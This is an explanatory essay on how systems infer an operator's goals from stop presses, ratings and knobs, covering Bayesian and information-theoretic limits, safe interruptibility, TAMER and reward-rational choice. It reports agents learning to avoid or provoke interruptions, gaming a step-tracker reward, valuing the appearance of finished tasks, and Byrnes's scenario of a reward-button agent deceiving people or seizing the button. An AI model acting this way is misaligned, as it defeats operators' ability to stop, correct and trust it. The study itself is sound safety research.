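# Inferring What an Operator Wants from Knobs, Buttons and Ratings

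## What a knob, a button or a rating can carry

People steer many AI systems through inputs that have only a handful of possible values. A driver taps the brake to take back control from a car's automation, a chatbot's user leaves a thumbs-up, and an engineer sets one number for how cautious a model should be. Such an input is a *thin signal*, and the person who gives it, whether a user or a designer of the system, is the *operator*. Thin signals are quick to give and easy to record, but they convey only a small part of the operator's goals, because an operator usually cares about many things at once and the input can express only one. Researchers in robotics, machine learning, interface design and the study of language work on inferring the goal from the signal, and they disagree about how much a system should conclude.

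A delivery robot is carrying a parcel along an office corridor, and its operator presses stop when it is halfway across a rug. The operator may want the robot off the rug, or may not mind the rug but think the robot is going too fast. The robot may have been heading for the wrong room, which the operator only noticed at that moment, or the operator's hand may have slipped. In all four cases, the robot's log contains the same entry, a single stop with its time and place.

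Real stop presses are at least this ambiguous. Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's partial driving automation about when and why it disengages, and sorted the answers into 35 kinds of reason. A few concern the car switching itself off, but most concern the driver switching it off. Drivers took over because they expected the car to fail (138 mentions), because it braked hard for no visible reason (25), because a passenger was uncomfortable (28) or because the car took the wrong route (15). Some switched the system off accidentally by applying the wrong amount of force to the wheel (10), and some could not name a reason (8). The counts come from a keyword search of the transcripts, so they are better evidence that each reason exists than of how common it is. A separate driver survey, *Do driver's characteristics, system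 performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?*, found that 76% of respondents switch the automation off when they do not trust it, and 68% when driving is fun. The car registers the same event in both cases, even though a driver who takes the wheel for fun has no complaint about the automation.

### Goals, behaviour and belief

The usual terms for this problem come from *reinforcement learning*, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a high score. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions that the system goes through during a run. For example, the robot might leave the mail room, turn left, and roll onto the rug at a metre per second. A *reward function* assigns each trajectory a score. A *policy* is the rule the system uses to pick an action in each state, and reinforcement learning adjusts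 the policy until the trajectories it produces score well.

In a textbook exercise an engineer writes the reward function down. Here nobody has. The reward function is the unknown score that would express what the operator wants, and the system has to estimate it. (It may not even exist in a tidy form. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people's preferences can be inconsistent, in matters of taste for instance, and then there may be no true reward function to find.)

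Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, illustrate their theory with a small grid world much like the office corridor, where a robot heads for a goal past a rug and the unknown reward function consists of three weights: one for avoiding the rug, one for not getting dirty, one for reaching the goal. A version for the delivery robot might be

score = *a* × (parcel reaches the right room) − *b* × (seconds on the rug) − *c* × (speed above walking pace).

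The sizes of *a*, *b* and *c* then describe what the operator wants. We have to infer all three numbers from the stop press, which is a single yes-or-no event. A real building would have far more numbers to infer.

The standard tool for reasoning backwards from an event to its cause is Bayesian inference. It starts from a *prior*, which is how probable each possible goal was before the signal came. It then needs a *likelihood* for each goal, meaning how probable the signal would be if that goal were the true one. Multiplying the two and rescaling the results so that they add up to one gives the *posterior*, the probability of each goal now that the signal has arrived:

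P(goal | press) = P(press | goal) × P(goal) / P(press).

With invented but not outlandish numbers, the press on the rug works out like this.

| What is true | Prior | Chance of a press if so | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator wants the robot off the rug | 10% | 50% | 0.0500 | 46.5% |
| The robot is going too fast | 10% | 30% | 0.0300 | 27.9% |
| The robot is heading for the wrong room | 5% | 40% | 0.0200 | 18.6% |
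| Nothing is wrong, and any press is a slip | 75% | 1% | 0.0075 | 7.0% |

The press is strong evidence that something is wrong, raising the probability from 25% to 93%, but it is much weaker evidence of what is wrong. The rug is the leading explanation, but the trouble is still slightly more likely to be something else.

The same press, with the same likelihoods, can lead the robot to quite different conclusions if its priors change. If the rug is pale and the robot's wheels are muddy, the prior for the rug might be 40% (with "nothing is wrong" down to 45%), and the posterior is 79%. If the robot has crossed the same rug every day for a month while the same operator watched and did nothing, the prior for the rug might be 1%. The posterior is then about 8%, and speed becomes the most likely explanation, at 47%.

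### Counting the bits

With information theory, we can calculate how much of a conclusion the signal itself can have supplied. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) *bits* of information. A fair coin flip carries one bit, and a one-in-eight event carries three because it is more surprising. A signal's *entropy* is the average information across its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and it is largest when all outcomes are equally likely. A signal with *n* possible values therefore carries at most log₂ *n* bits on average.

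A five-point rating can carry at most log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, and only if operators use all five points equally often. A stop button that the operator either presses or leaves alone during a run can carry at most one bit. If the log also records the second in which the operator pressed it during a one-minute run, there are 61 possible outcomes and the maximum rises to 5.9 bits. A slider with 101 positions can carry up to 6.7 bits in theory, but people can reliably tell apart only about 10 to 15 positions along a line, so 3 to 4 bits is more realistic.

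Averages fall quickly once one outcome dominates. For a yes-or-no signal with probability *p* of a yes, the entropy is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

In *bits per sample*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applies this formula to language models that learn from a pass or a fail at the end of each attempt. The average information is highest when the model passes half the time, and it approaches zero when the model almost always passes or fails. Optional feedback has the same problem. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on roughly 0.1% of its messages. With *p* = 0.001, a heart carries about 10 bits and its absence carries 0.0014. The average is 0.011 bits per message, so it takes nearly ninety messages to collect as much information as one fair coin toss.

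Ten bits measures how surprising the heart is, not how much it reveals about what made the answer good, since some of the surprise is only about which users ever leave hearts. Metz and colleagues think rarity should still count in the interpretation, because someone who seldom uses an optional thumb probably saves it for answers that are very good or very bad. That is a reasonable guess about how strongly the user felt, but it doesn't help identify what the user was reacting to.

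The general limit is a short piece of algebra. Write G for the goal and S for the signal. The information that the signal carries about the goal, their *mutual information*, is

I(G; S) = H(S) − H(S | G) ≤ H(S),

where H(S | G) is the unpredictability that would remain in the signal even for someone who knew the goal: slips, moods, habits, whether the operator was looking. This term is never negative, so a signal cannot on average carry more information about the goal than it carries in total. In the example above the robot would expect a press on about 11% of such crossings, which gives the button an entropy of 0.49 bits. Noise of the kind just listed accounts for 0.30 of them. What remains, on average, is just under 0.2 bits per crossing about what the operator wants.

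Making the robot more intelligent does not raise that limit. Suppose the robot concludes from the press that its operator worries about dirt on pale fabrics and would like every robot in the building to go round them. Nearly all of that conclusion came from the prior and the context, because the press only selected among ideas the robot already had.

Thin signals can still be useful, though, because selecting is sometimes enough. The AI company Thinking Machines trained a language model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, and the only feedback was whether the answer was correct. At one bit per attempt, that is about 320,000 bits for the whole run, or 40 kilobytes. The company reasoned that so little information should fit into a very small add-on to the model. Its *LoRA Without Regret* reports that training an add-on with some 3 million adjustable numbers worked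 as well as retraining all 8 billion in the full model.

The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers an explanation, which it presents as speculative. A pretrained model can already do almost everything the task requires, so the few bits it gets, all aimed at success on that task, only have to change it slightly. The same bits could never teach it language from scratch. As before, most of the information comes from the prior, and this is probably the best argument for inferring a lot from a small signal. But the essay assumes, in a footnote, that the reward is exactly what its designers care about. That is nearly true for a mathematics problem with a known answer, but when an operator presses a stop button, the main question is whether the press captures exactly what the operator cares about.

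### What each signal acts on

Bits measure how much a signal can carry but not what it concerns, and knobs, stop buttons and ratings differ a good deal in what they concern. A knob sets a quantity that stays in effect. A stop button interrupts a course of action that is under way, and a rating judges something that is already over.

Suppose the delivery robot has a speed knob, a stop button and a way to rate its deliveries. Its operator turns the speed down from 5 to 3 while thinking of the crowded corridor by the lifts. The setting also applies in the empty warehouse, where the operator may never have pictured the robot. The operator presses stop because of what they expect to happen next, so the robot may have done nothing wrong yet, and they often have to decide in a hurry. They give a rating later, under less pressure and after seeing how things turned out, but two stars might be for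 the rug, the late arrival or the dent in the parcel.

In Metz and colleagues' formal scheme, a piece of feedback is a value attached to a *target*, which is some portion of behaviour. The target can be a single action, such as putting one object on a shelf, or a whole trajectory, such as cleaning a room. A knob, button or rating supplies the value but often leaves the target unspecified, so the system has to infer it from other information.

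Users are also unsure what their feedback applies to. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 32 collected user feedback, most commonly through thumbs up and down. They then tested feedback designs with 13 eBay users. Even when a simple feature showed only one generated item, participants disagreed on whether the thumbs rated that item or the whole feature. Five stars did not help. Their scope also seemed unclear, and one participant complained of too many shades of grey. The sample is small and comes from one marketplace, but the result is consistent with the algebra. Replacing two thumbs with five stars raises the maximum information per rating from 1 bit to 2.32 bits, but the extra capacity is useless if it only captures users' hesitation.

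### Two errors and four readings

A system can infer too much or too little from a signal that carries little information. *Over-reading* means drawing a stronger or wider conclusion than the signal supports. The robot over-reads if it treats the 46.5% for the rug as settled. It also over-reads if it is right about this rug but then permanently avoids every carpet and doormat in the building, for every operator. Jeon and colleagues, who generally favour extracting more from human behaviour, warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person can end up with a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

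The opposite error is to ignore what a signal plainly shows. A robot makes this error if it halts, waits until its operator has walked away, and then finishes the crossing at the same speed, despite a 93% probability that something was wrong. If it does the same the next day, the operator will have to press stop every time.

There are four main positions on where to stand between these errors. On the *literal reading*, a signal is a command to carry out or a quantity to maximise, so the robot halts and infers nothing more. On the *evidence reading*, the press is a noisy choice by someone who could have let the robot continue, and the robot should infer which goals would make that choice sensible. On the *communicative reading*, the press is a message from someone who expects the robot to interpret it, and that expectation is also evidence of what the operator meant. On the *cautious reading*,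 the press reveals very little about the goal, so a robot standing on a rug with four possible explanations for the press should conclude little and ask.

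## The literal reading: do what the signal says

On the literal reading, the press halts the robot on the rug and does nothing else. If the operator turns the speed knob to 3, the robot travels at 3, whether it is in a crowded corridor or an empty warehouse. A calibrated slider, whose numbers stand for measured amounts, is the strictest version of such a knob. There are good reasons to build controls this way, though it can look unimaginative.

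One advantage of the literal reading is that the operator knows what a press will do. A robot that interprets the press reaches a conclusion that depends heavily on its priors, which the operator cannot see. If its response depended on that conclusion, the operator could not be sure what would happen. A literal robot halts whether the operator pressed the button because of the rug, the speed or the wrong room, or pressed it by accident. Each accidental press stops the robot for a few seconds, which seems a small drawback for a button that always does the same thing.

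Such a button is also easy to test. If an engineer presses it 300 times in conditions like those the robot will meet, and the robot halts every time, the engineer can be 95% confident that the button fails less than 1% of the time. To test whether the robot has worked out *why* the operator pressed, the engineer would need a record of the operator's reasons, which the log doesn't contain.

If a literal robot runs over somebody's foot, investigators can compare when the operator pressed stop with when the wheels stopped. If the robot interprets the signal instead, they would also have to argue about whether its estimate of the operator's wishes was reasonable. The literal robot also needs no model of the operator, so it cannot act on a wrong one.

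### Stop as a command

Industrial machinery already works like this. The international standard for emergency stops, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires that a single human action can trigger the stop, that the stop works at all times, and that it overrides the machine's other functions. The stop also latches, meaning it stays engaged until someone resets it. A literal robot with a latched stop would therefore stay where it was on the rug after its operator walked away, rather than finish crossing.

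Even under the literal reading, somebody has to decide what "stop" means. According to a European Commission document, an emergency-stop device is meant to stop a machine's hazardous functions as quickly as possible without creating further risks. Cutting the power suits a circular saw, but it would be a bad way to stop a drone in mid-air, and a delivery robot on a ramp needs its brakes. The rule that translates a button press into the machine's behaviour is called its *grounding*. Under the literal reading, the designer settles this rule once, before anyone presses the button, and can print it in the manual.

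The European Union's AI Act extends the idea from machines to AI systems. Article 14 covers human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to enable overseers to interrupt such a system with a stop button or something similar, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and the system must be able to "come to a halt in a safe state". Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. The article does not require the system to infer anything from the button press.

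The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. It did so mainly because technical standards were late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date. Under the amendment, Article 14 will not apply directly to machinery, which would include a delivery robot. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements for high-risk AI into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

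### Keeping the stop out of what the robot learns

Unlike a saw, a robot that learns by reinforcement may behave differently after an emergency stop. Each halt changes the rewards the robot collects, and its policy adjusts to those rewards whether or not anyone meant the halt as a lesson.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. These rewards are correct, because carrying matters more. But it rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and brings it in, so it earns nothing. Carrying now earns 0.5 on average, which is less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The person only wanted to get the robot out of the rain. Even without a model of that person, the robot has read too much into the shutdown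 by counting it against carrying boxes.

A more capable learner might disable the button, a danger that the off-switch game models mathematically. If interruptions happened to lead to high rewards, it might provoke them instead. Orseau and Armstrong want a learner that neither avoids nor seeks interruptions. However often people have interrupted it, it should learn to act as if nobody will ever do so again. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) explains the idea roughly as having the agent update after an interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected, so there is no surprise to learn from. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted runs from the training data can introduce a bias of its own.

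They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own policy instead of an event in its surroundings. Write π(*a* | *s*) for the probability that the robot's normal policy picks action *a* in state *s*, and π_INT for the policy that takes over during an interruption, such as "brake and stand still". The robot then follows

π′(*a* | *s*) = θ I(*s*) π_INT(*a* | *s*) + (1 − θ I(*s*)) π(*a* | *s*).

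Here I(*s*) is 1 where the operator calls for a stop and 0 otherwise, and θ is the probability that a call takes effect.

The learning rule must then ignore the forced actions. Two classic rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ on this by a single term. Both keep a table of values Q(*s*, *a*), each an estimate of the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After every step, both move the relevant entry a little way towards a new estimate:

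Q-learning: *r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′), taking the best action *a*′ in the table;

Sarsa: *r* + γ Q(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action the robot actually takes next.

In both, *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, even if the operator has just forced the robot to do something else. Orseau and Armstrong prove that it is therefore already safely interruptible, provided the robot keeps trying every action in every state. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually took. If that was a forced halt on the rug, the halt lowers the value of approaching the rug, and the robot learns to keep away. A small change to Sarsa fixes this by replacing the forced action in the update with one drawn from the robot's normal policy.

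One of their proofs shows how an agent can get more reward by avoiding interruptions. The agent can get a reward of 1 per step on a route where people sometimes interrupt it, or 0.9 per step by staying where nobody does. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the route is worth 2 in total without interruptions, but less than 1.75 once interruptions take effect at least half the time. Staying put is worth 1.8, so an agent that counts interruptions as part of the task will stay there permanently.

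The guarantee requires that some stop commands have no effect, which would trouble a safety engineer. If the operator always stops the robot at the edge of the rug, it never learns what lies beyond, so θ has to start below 1 and rise gradually. On one of the schedules that Orseau and Armstrong propose, θ = 1 − *c*/log *t* after *t* steps, with *c* between 0 and 1. With *c* = 1, about 7% of stop commands would still have no effect after a million steps. A smaller *c* reduces that share but slows the learning. An operator who holds the button down gets another chance at every step, but this still doesn't meet the emergency-stop standard, which requires a stop to work at all times. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster.

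"Safely Interruptible Agents" also leaves open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can easily get the same guarantee. This question matters more now than in 2016 because most reinforcement learning on language models uses methods of this kind. The paper also notes that a learner should not ignore every kind of stop. A robot that is switched off at two o'clock every night should plan for it and avoid being halfway through a job.

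### Rating as a quantity

Under the literal reading, a robot stops when the operator presses the stop button. A rating doesn't specify an action to carry out, so the robot treats it as an amount and tries to collect as much of it as possible.

TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", is a clear early example. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, designed it so that people who could not program could train an agent by signalling approval and disapproval. The agent has no other reward function. It learns to predict the trainer's ratings and does whatever it predicts the trainer will rate highest. For the delivery robot, one round would go like this:

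1. The robot describes each action it could take now as a list of features *f*(*s*, *a*), such as whether the action would put it on a rug.
2. It predicts a rating for each action by multiplying the features by a list of weights *w* and adding up the results: Ĥ(*s*, *a*) = *w* · *f*(*s*, *a*). It takes the action with the highest prediction.
3. The operator presses a key, which gives a rating *h*, and the robot computes its error, *h* − Ĥ(*s*, *a*).
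4. It corrects the weights by a fraction η of the error: *w* ← *w* + η (*h* − Ĥ(*s*, *a*)) *f*(*s*, *a*).

Suppose the robot predicted −0.2 for rolling onto the rug and the operator gave it −1. The error is −0.8, and with η = 0.1 the weight on "on a rug" drops by 0.08. After enough such ratings, the robot predicts a higher rating for going round the rug than for rolling onto it. If the operator presses nothing, the robot skips steps 3 and 4. Knox and Stone explain that a silent trainer may have looked away, or may have stopped training because the agent is already good enough.

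TAMER's rule for choosing an action looks only at the next rating:

choose the action *a* that maximises Ĥ(*s*, *a*).

An ordinary reinforcement learner that used the ratings as its rewards would add them up over time:

choose the policy that maximises E[*h*₀ + γ*h*₁ + γ²*h*₂ + …],

where E means the average over what might happen and *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂ are the ratings at successive steps. Setting γ to 0 leaves only the first term, which is what TAMER maximises.

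Knox and Stone look only one rating ahead because they assume that the trainer has already considered the consequences of each action. A thumbs-down for crossing the rug then already includes the later effects, and adding them again would count them twice. Suppose the right room is two steps away, and an operator gives +1 whenever the robot moves a step closer and nothing when it backs away. With γ = 0.9, finishing the delivery is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, while stepping forward and back forever is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 5.3, so a robot that adds up its ratings never arrives. The TAMER robot predicts +1 for a step forward and 0 for a step back, so it keeps moving forward and delivers the parcel. Experiments on how people use reward and punishment are needed to tell whether they really do rate single actions in this way.

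TAMER does model one thing about the person, their reaction time. In one of Knox and Stone's test tasks, a simulated car had to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to rate single actions, so it spread the credit for each rating evenly over the two or three actions it had taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

Nineteen people trained agents on the car task and nine trained agents to play Tetris, using one key for good and one for bad. At least a quarter of the trainers in each group could not program. By the third game, the Tetris agents were clearing an average of 66 lines. The best earlier methods had learned almost nothing by then, although some reached hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. In the car task, the human-trained agents beat a well-tuned Sarsa learner for the first five attempts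 and then performed about the same.

The agent that took ratings literally learned quickly from very little feedback and then levelled off. But Knox and Stone told their trainers which score to aim for, and then measured that score. This shows that trainers can convey a goal with two keys when everyone already agrees on what it is. An operator who is bothered by something nobody has specified has a harder task.

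### Trading presses for work

In TAMER, a person rates what the agent has just done. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Reward button alignment* (2025), considers offering the agent a button press as a reward for work it has not yet done. The agent would be a future general-purpose AI that learns by reinforcement and plans using a model of the world, as Byrnes thinks human brains do.

The designers wire an agent's reward to a physical button and press it a few times while the agent watches on video. They remove competing rewards such as curiosity, or at least keep them small. Byrnes expects the agent to end up wanting the button pressed, in the sense that its plans will aim at presses, much as a few doses of an addictive drug leave a person wanting more. People can then offer button presses in exchange for work. In one of Byrnes's examples, the agent gets $100,000, and its owner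 promises to press the button if the owner can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account and a year of checks turns up no law-breaking or other misconduct. The agent has reason to believe this promise only if the owner has kept such promises before.

This is the purest form of the literal reading of a reward. The press carries no information about what the owner cares about, because all of that information is in the terms of the deal. The owner needs lawyers and accountants to check the result but doesn't need the agent to understand anyone's deeper wishes.

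Byrnes calls it "a terrible plan" and advises abandoning the whole line of thinking. The agent would care about getting the button pressed, not about the owner's long-term interests. As long as it can get presses only by working, pursuing them also serves the owner. Once it can trick or force people into pressing the button, or take the button for itself, working is a slower way to get presses, and anyone who might disconnect the button is an obstacle. Byrnes expects a sufficiently powerful agent of this kind to try to wipe out most or all of humanity if it can.

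The objection applies to any system that maximises a signal. Byrnes gives another example in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton. A user asks an AI to improve their fitness, and the AI is rewarded for the steps counted by the user's wearable tracker. Strapping the tracker to a paint shaker would earn more reward than walking. The step count was supposed to show that the user was exercising, just as the button press was supposed to show that the owner was satisfied, but the AI can produce either signal without the exercise or the satisfaction.

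Byrnes takes one use of the button seriously, as a temporary measure. People could offer an agent button presses for inventing a better way to align AI, and have a second copy of the agent argue against each proposal. Byrnes thinks this would probably still fail, because a plan could be convincing and wrong, and both copies would want to get hold of the buttons. Hiding the button from the agent, so that the reward simply arrives after good work, would remove the obvious target. But Byrnes argues in the comments that such an agent would probably come to value *seeming* to complete its tasks, because that is what the hidden judge can see. Another commenter suggested that an agent seeking short-term reward might be easier to manage, for a time, than one scheming towards a distant goal.

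Byrnes argues all this by analogy with brains and addiction, without an experiment, and the argument is about systems he expects in the future. The claim about powerful agents seizing buttons depends heavily on the analogy, while the paint shaker example assumes only that a measure is easier to fake than to earn.

### The next rug

The press on the rug was strong evidence that something was wrong, but a literal robot makes no use of it. It halts, its operator resets it, and the next day it rolls onto the same rug at the same speed. The theorem guarantees this behaviour for a safely interruptible robot. If the reward function favours the route across the rug, the robot will favour it in the long run however often the operator presses stop. Orseau and Armstrong can accept this because they assume that the reward function is correct. But an operator with a pale rug may be pressing stop because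 the reward function has no term for rugs. In that case the robot is discarding its only sign of the mistake, and the operator will have to press stop again on every later rug.

TAMER does better because the lower weight on "on a rug" applies to every rug in the building, including ones the robot has never crossed. But it generalizes the disapproval using the features the designer listed, which may have little to do with why the operator disapproved. If the operator disapproved because the robot was going too fast, and the list includes rugs but not speed, the robot will learn to go around rugs but won't slow down in the tiled corridor.

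## The evidence reading: the signal as a choice that reveals a goal

On the evidence reading, a stop press is informative mainly because the operator could have let the robot keep moving. The robot still halts, but it also infers from that choice how it should behave afterwards.

The rug example used invented numbers for the chance of a press under each goal (50% if the rug was the problem, 30% if it was the speed). Jeon and colleagues provide a formula for such numbers, as part of a scheme they call *reward-rational implicit choice*. The choice is implicit because nobody gives the operator a list of options.

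### From a press to a belief

The designer begins by writing down the *choice set*, the options the operator could have taken. A stop button has two, pressing it and doing nothing. A reward function scores trajectories and not button presses, so each option also needs a grounding, including the option the operator didn't take. Jeon and colleagues ground them like this:

- doing nothing stands for the trajectory the robot was about to follow;
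- pressing stop stands for the same trajectory up to the press, and then standing still until the run ends.

The press is now a comparison between two trajectories, one of which never happened. The operator, on this account, makes a *Boltzmann-rational* choice, in which better options are exponentially more likely. Write *r* for the reward function, *C* for the choice set and ψ(*c*) for the trajectory that option *c* stands for. Then

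P(*c* | *r*) = exp(β *r*(ψ(*c*))) / Σ exp(β *r*(ψ(*c*′))),

where the sum runs over every option *c*′ in *C*. The number β describes how reliably the operator picks the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best. With only two options, the formula reduces to

P(stop | *r*) = 1 / (1 + exp(β*D*)), where *D* = *r*(continue) − *r*(halt).

The robot uses this as the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

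Psychologists and economists have long used an exponential to model choices, and Jeon and colleagues add another justification for it. Suppose we know only that operators settle for something good enough, so that on average their choices fall short of the best option by some amount ε. Of the many patterns of choice that fit this description, the Boltzmann formula has the highest entropy, meaning that using it adds no assumption about the operator beyond the average shortfall. A larger ε corresponds to a smaller β. This makes the formula a reasonable default for a designer who knows nothing else about the operator, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

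Now take two candidate goals for the press on the rug. Under goal A, the operator wants the parcel and doesn't mind the rug, so finishing the crossing is worth 2 points more than halting. Under goal B, the wheels are ruining the rug, and finishing is worth 2 points less. With β = 1, the chance of a press is 1/(1 + e²) = 0.12 under A and 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88 under B. If the robot started with even odds, it now gives B a probability of 0.88. If it started out 90% sure of A, it gets

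P(B | stop) = (0.88 × 0.1) / (0.88 × 0.1 + 0.12 × 0.9) = 0.45,

and still thinks A slightly more likely. The press is equally strong in both cases, multiplying the odds on B by e², or about 7.4. That turns odds of 1 to 1 into 7.4 to 1, but odds of 1 to 9 into only 0.8 to 1.

The choice of β matters as much as the prior:

| β | Chance of a press under A | P(B) after a press, from a prior of 0.5 | P(B) after a press, from a prior of 0.1 |
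|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | 0.9996 |

The robot can't learn β from one press. It also can't separate β from the size of the stakes, because the formula contains only their product, β*D*. A careful operator with a mild preference could press as often as a careless one with a strong preference.

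A high β also makes the robot give a single press far too much weight. At β = 5, a press has only a 1-in-22,000 chance of happening under goal A, so one press makes the robot almost certain of B. But some of Nordhoff's drivers had switched off their automation by accident, and accidents don't become exponentially rarer as the stakes rise. One simple fix is to allow a fixed chance of an accidental press, say 1%, under every goal. The press can then multiply the odds on B by at most 100, and a robot that began 90% sure of A ends up no more than 92% sure of B.

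As β goes to infinity, the probabilities drop out and leave an inequality:

*r*(ψ(*c**)) ≥ *r*(ψ(*c*)) for every option *c* in *C*,

where *c** is the option the operator chose. A press then eliminates every reward function under which continuing beats halting. If the reward function is a weighted sum, like the delivery robot's score, each such inequality makes a flat cut through the space of possible weights and discards one side. This is easy to compute with, and many algorithms do it. The drawback is that one accidental press can discard the true goal permanently.

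### What the halted robot stands for

The grounding looks like a technicality, but it can reverse the conclusion. Recall the delivery robot's three weights: *a* for reaching the right room, *b* for seconds on the rug and *c* for speed above walking pace. Suppose that at the moment of the press the robot needs four more seconds to clear the rug, the run has sixty seconds left, and the robot is moving *v* faster than walking pace. Continuing would earn *a* − 4*b* − *cv* from then on. Halting, under the grounding above, leaves the robot standing on the rug for a full minute and earns −60*b*. In the high-β limit, a press therefore implies

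*cv* ≥ *a* + 56*b*.

So the robot concludes that the operator is complaining about its speed. Dislike of the rug now counts against pressing, since pressing keeps the robot on the rug. If the operator instead expects to walk over and lift the robot off, halting earns about 0, and the press implies

4*b* + *cv* ≥ *a*.

This is closer to what most people would have guessed, that the rug and the speed together outweigh the delivery. It still doesn't separate the effect of the rug from that of the speed. The numbers for goals A and B above were based on this second grounding, though the text didn't say so.

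More presses do not necessarily help. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) use the same model of a stop and prove that it can only constrain the weights of features that occur somewhere along the stopped trajectory, because it compares that trajectory with its own first part. The robot may learn about rugs, speed and parcels from the press on the rug, but it can't learn about a staircase in another wing. If the operator compares two different routes, one of which uses the stairs, the robot can learn about stairs as well.

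They also measured how much each kind of signal narrows the set of possible reward functions in a small grid world. With five signals of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest set and stops left the largest. With unlimited signals, comparisons narrowed the set more than demonstrations did, and stops still narrowed it least. As the number of stops rose from one to twenty, the set shrank slowly and then levelled off, because later stops mostly ruled out reward functions that earlier ones had already eliminated.

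In another test, an algorithm chose the most informative lessons from a collection of 50 grid worlds containing lava. The measure was *regret*, the value lost by acting on the inferred goal instead of the true one. Comparisons, corrections and demonstrations brought the average regret to 0.000, while stops left it at 0.188. But when Larian and colleagues drew the signals at random, stops did better than comparisons. Whether the robot touched lava mattered most in these worlds, and a stop tended to come just before it did. The two random routes in a comparison seldom differed in whether they touched lava. All of these results come from a simulated teacher who never makes a mistake, so the results for real operators would presumably be worse.

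A further limit, proved by Larian and colleagues, is that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward function ambiguous if that environment never separates the features that matter. If the delivery robot always speeds up on the rug and nowhere else, the operator can't reveal which of the two they mind, however many times they press stop. The robot would need to drive fast on another surface, such as a tiled corridor, to find out.

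### Ratings and expectations

TAMER treated a rating as an amount of approval to predict and collect. On the evidence reading, a rating is also a choice between two options, reward and punishment, and Jeon and colleagues ground it in what the operator expected. A reward stands for the trajectory the robot actually followed. A punishment stands for the trajectory the operator had expected, which may never have happened. With ξ_R for the robot's trajectory and ξ_E for the expected one,

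P(reward | *r*) = exp(β *r*(ξ_R)) / (exp(β *r*(ξ_R)) + exp(β *r*(ξ_E))).

Suppose the operator expected the robot to go round the rug, but the robot went across. Under goal A, crossing is worth 1 point more than going round because it is quicker, while under goal B it is worth 1 point less. With β = 1, the chance of a thumbs-down is 0.27 under A and 0.73 under B, so a thumbs-down multiplies the odds on B by about 2.7.

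To use this reading, the robot has to guess what the operator expected. If they expected it to cross the rug slowly, the same thumbs-down is evidence about speed but not much about rugs. If they expected exactly what the robot did, the expected and actual trajectories are the same, so the formula gives a probability of one half under every goal and the rating carries no information. A robot that has become good at its job would therefore learn nothing from a thumbs-up, whereas under the literal reading a thumbs-up is always useful.

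### Past mistakes or future ones

Under Jeon and colleagues' grounding, the operator stops the robot because of what it was about to do. But the operator usually can't see the robot's plan. If the robot was going to steer off the rug half a second later, the operator pressed the button to prevent a crossing that the robot hadn't planned.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model this expectation directly. In their scheme, a person supervises a robot and may take over at any moment, without first seeing the robot's next move. They step in when the move they would make themselves looks sufficiently better than the move they expect from the robot:

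P(intervene) = Φ(value of own move − expected value of the robot's move − *c*).

Here Φ turns a number into a probability using the normal distribution, and *c* measures the effort of stepping in (it is unrelated to the speed weight). If the operator's own move is worth 2 points more than the one they expect, they intervene with probability 98% when *c* is 0, but only 16% when *c* is 3. Not intervening is therefore informative too, but it's weak evidence of approval when the operator would have to run the length of the corridor to reach the robot.

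Korkmaz and Bıyık train the robot on the times when the supervisor doesn't intervene as well as the times when they do. On four simulated tasks, with data from 15 runs, their method scored best or tied for best against five others. The test favored their method, since the simulated supervisors followed the same formula that the robot used to interpret them.

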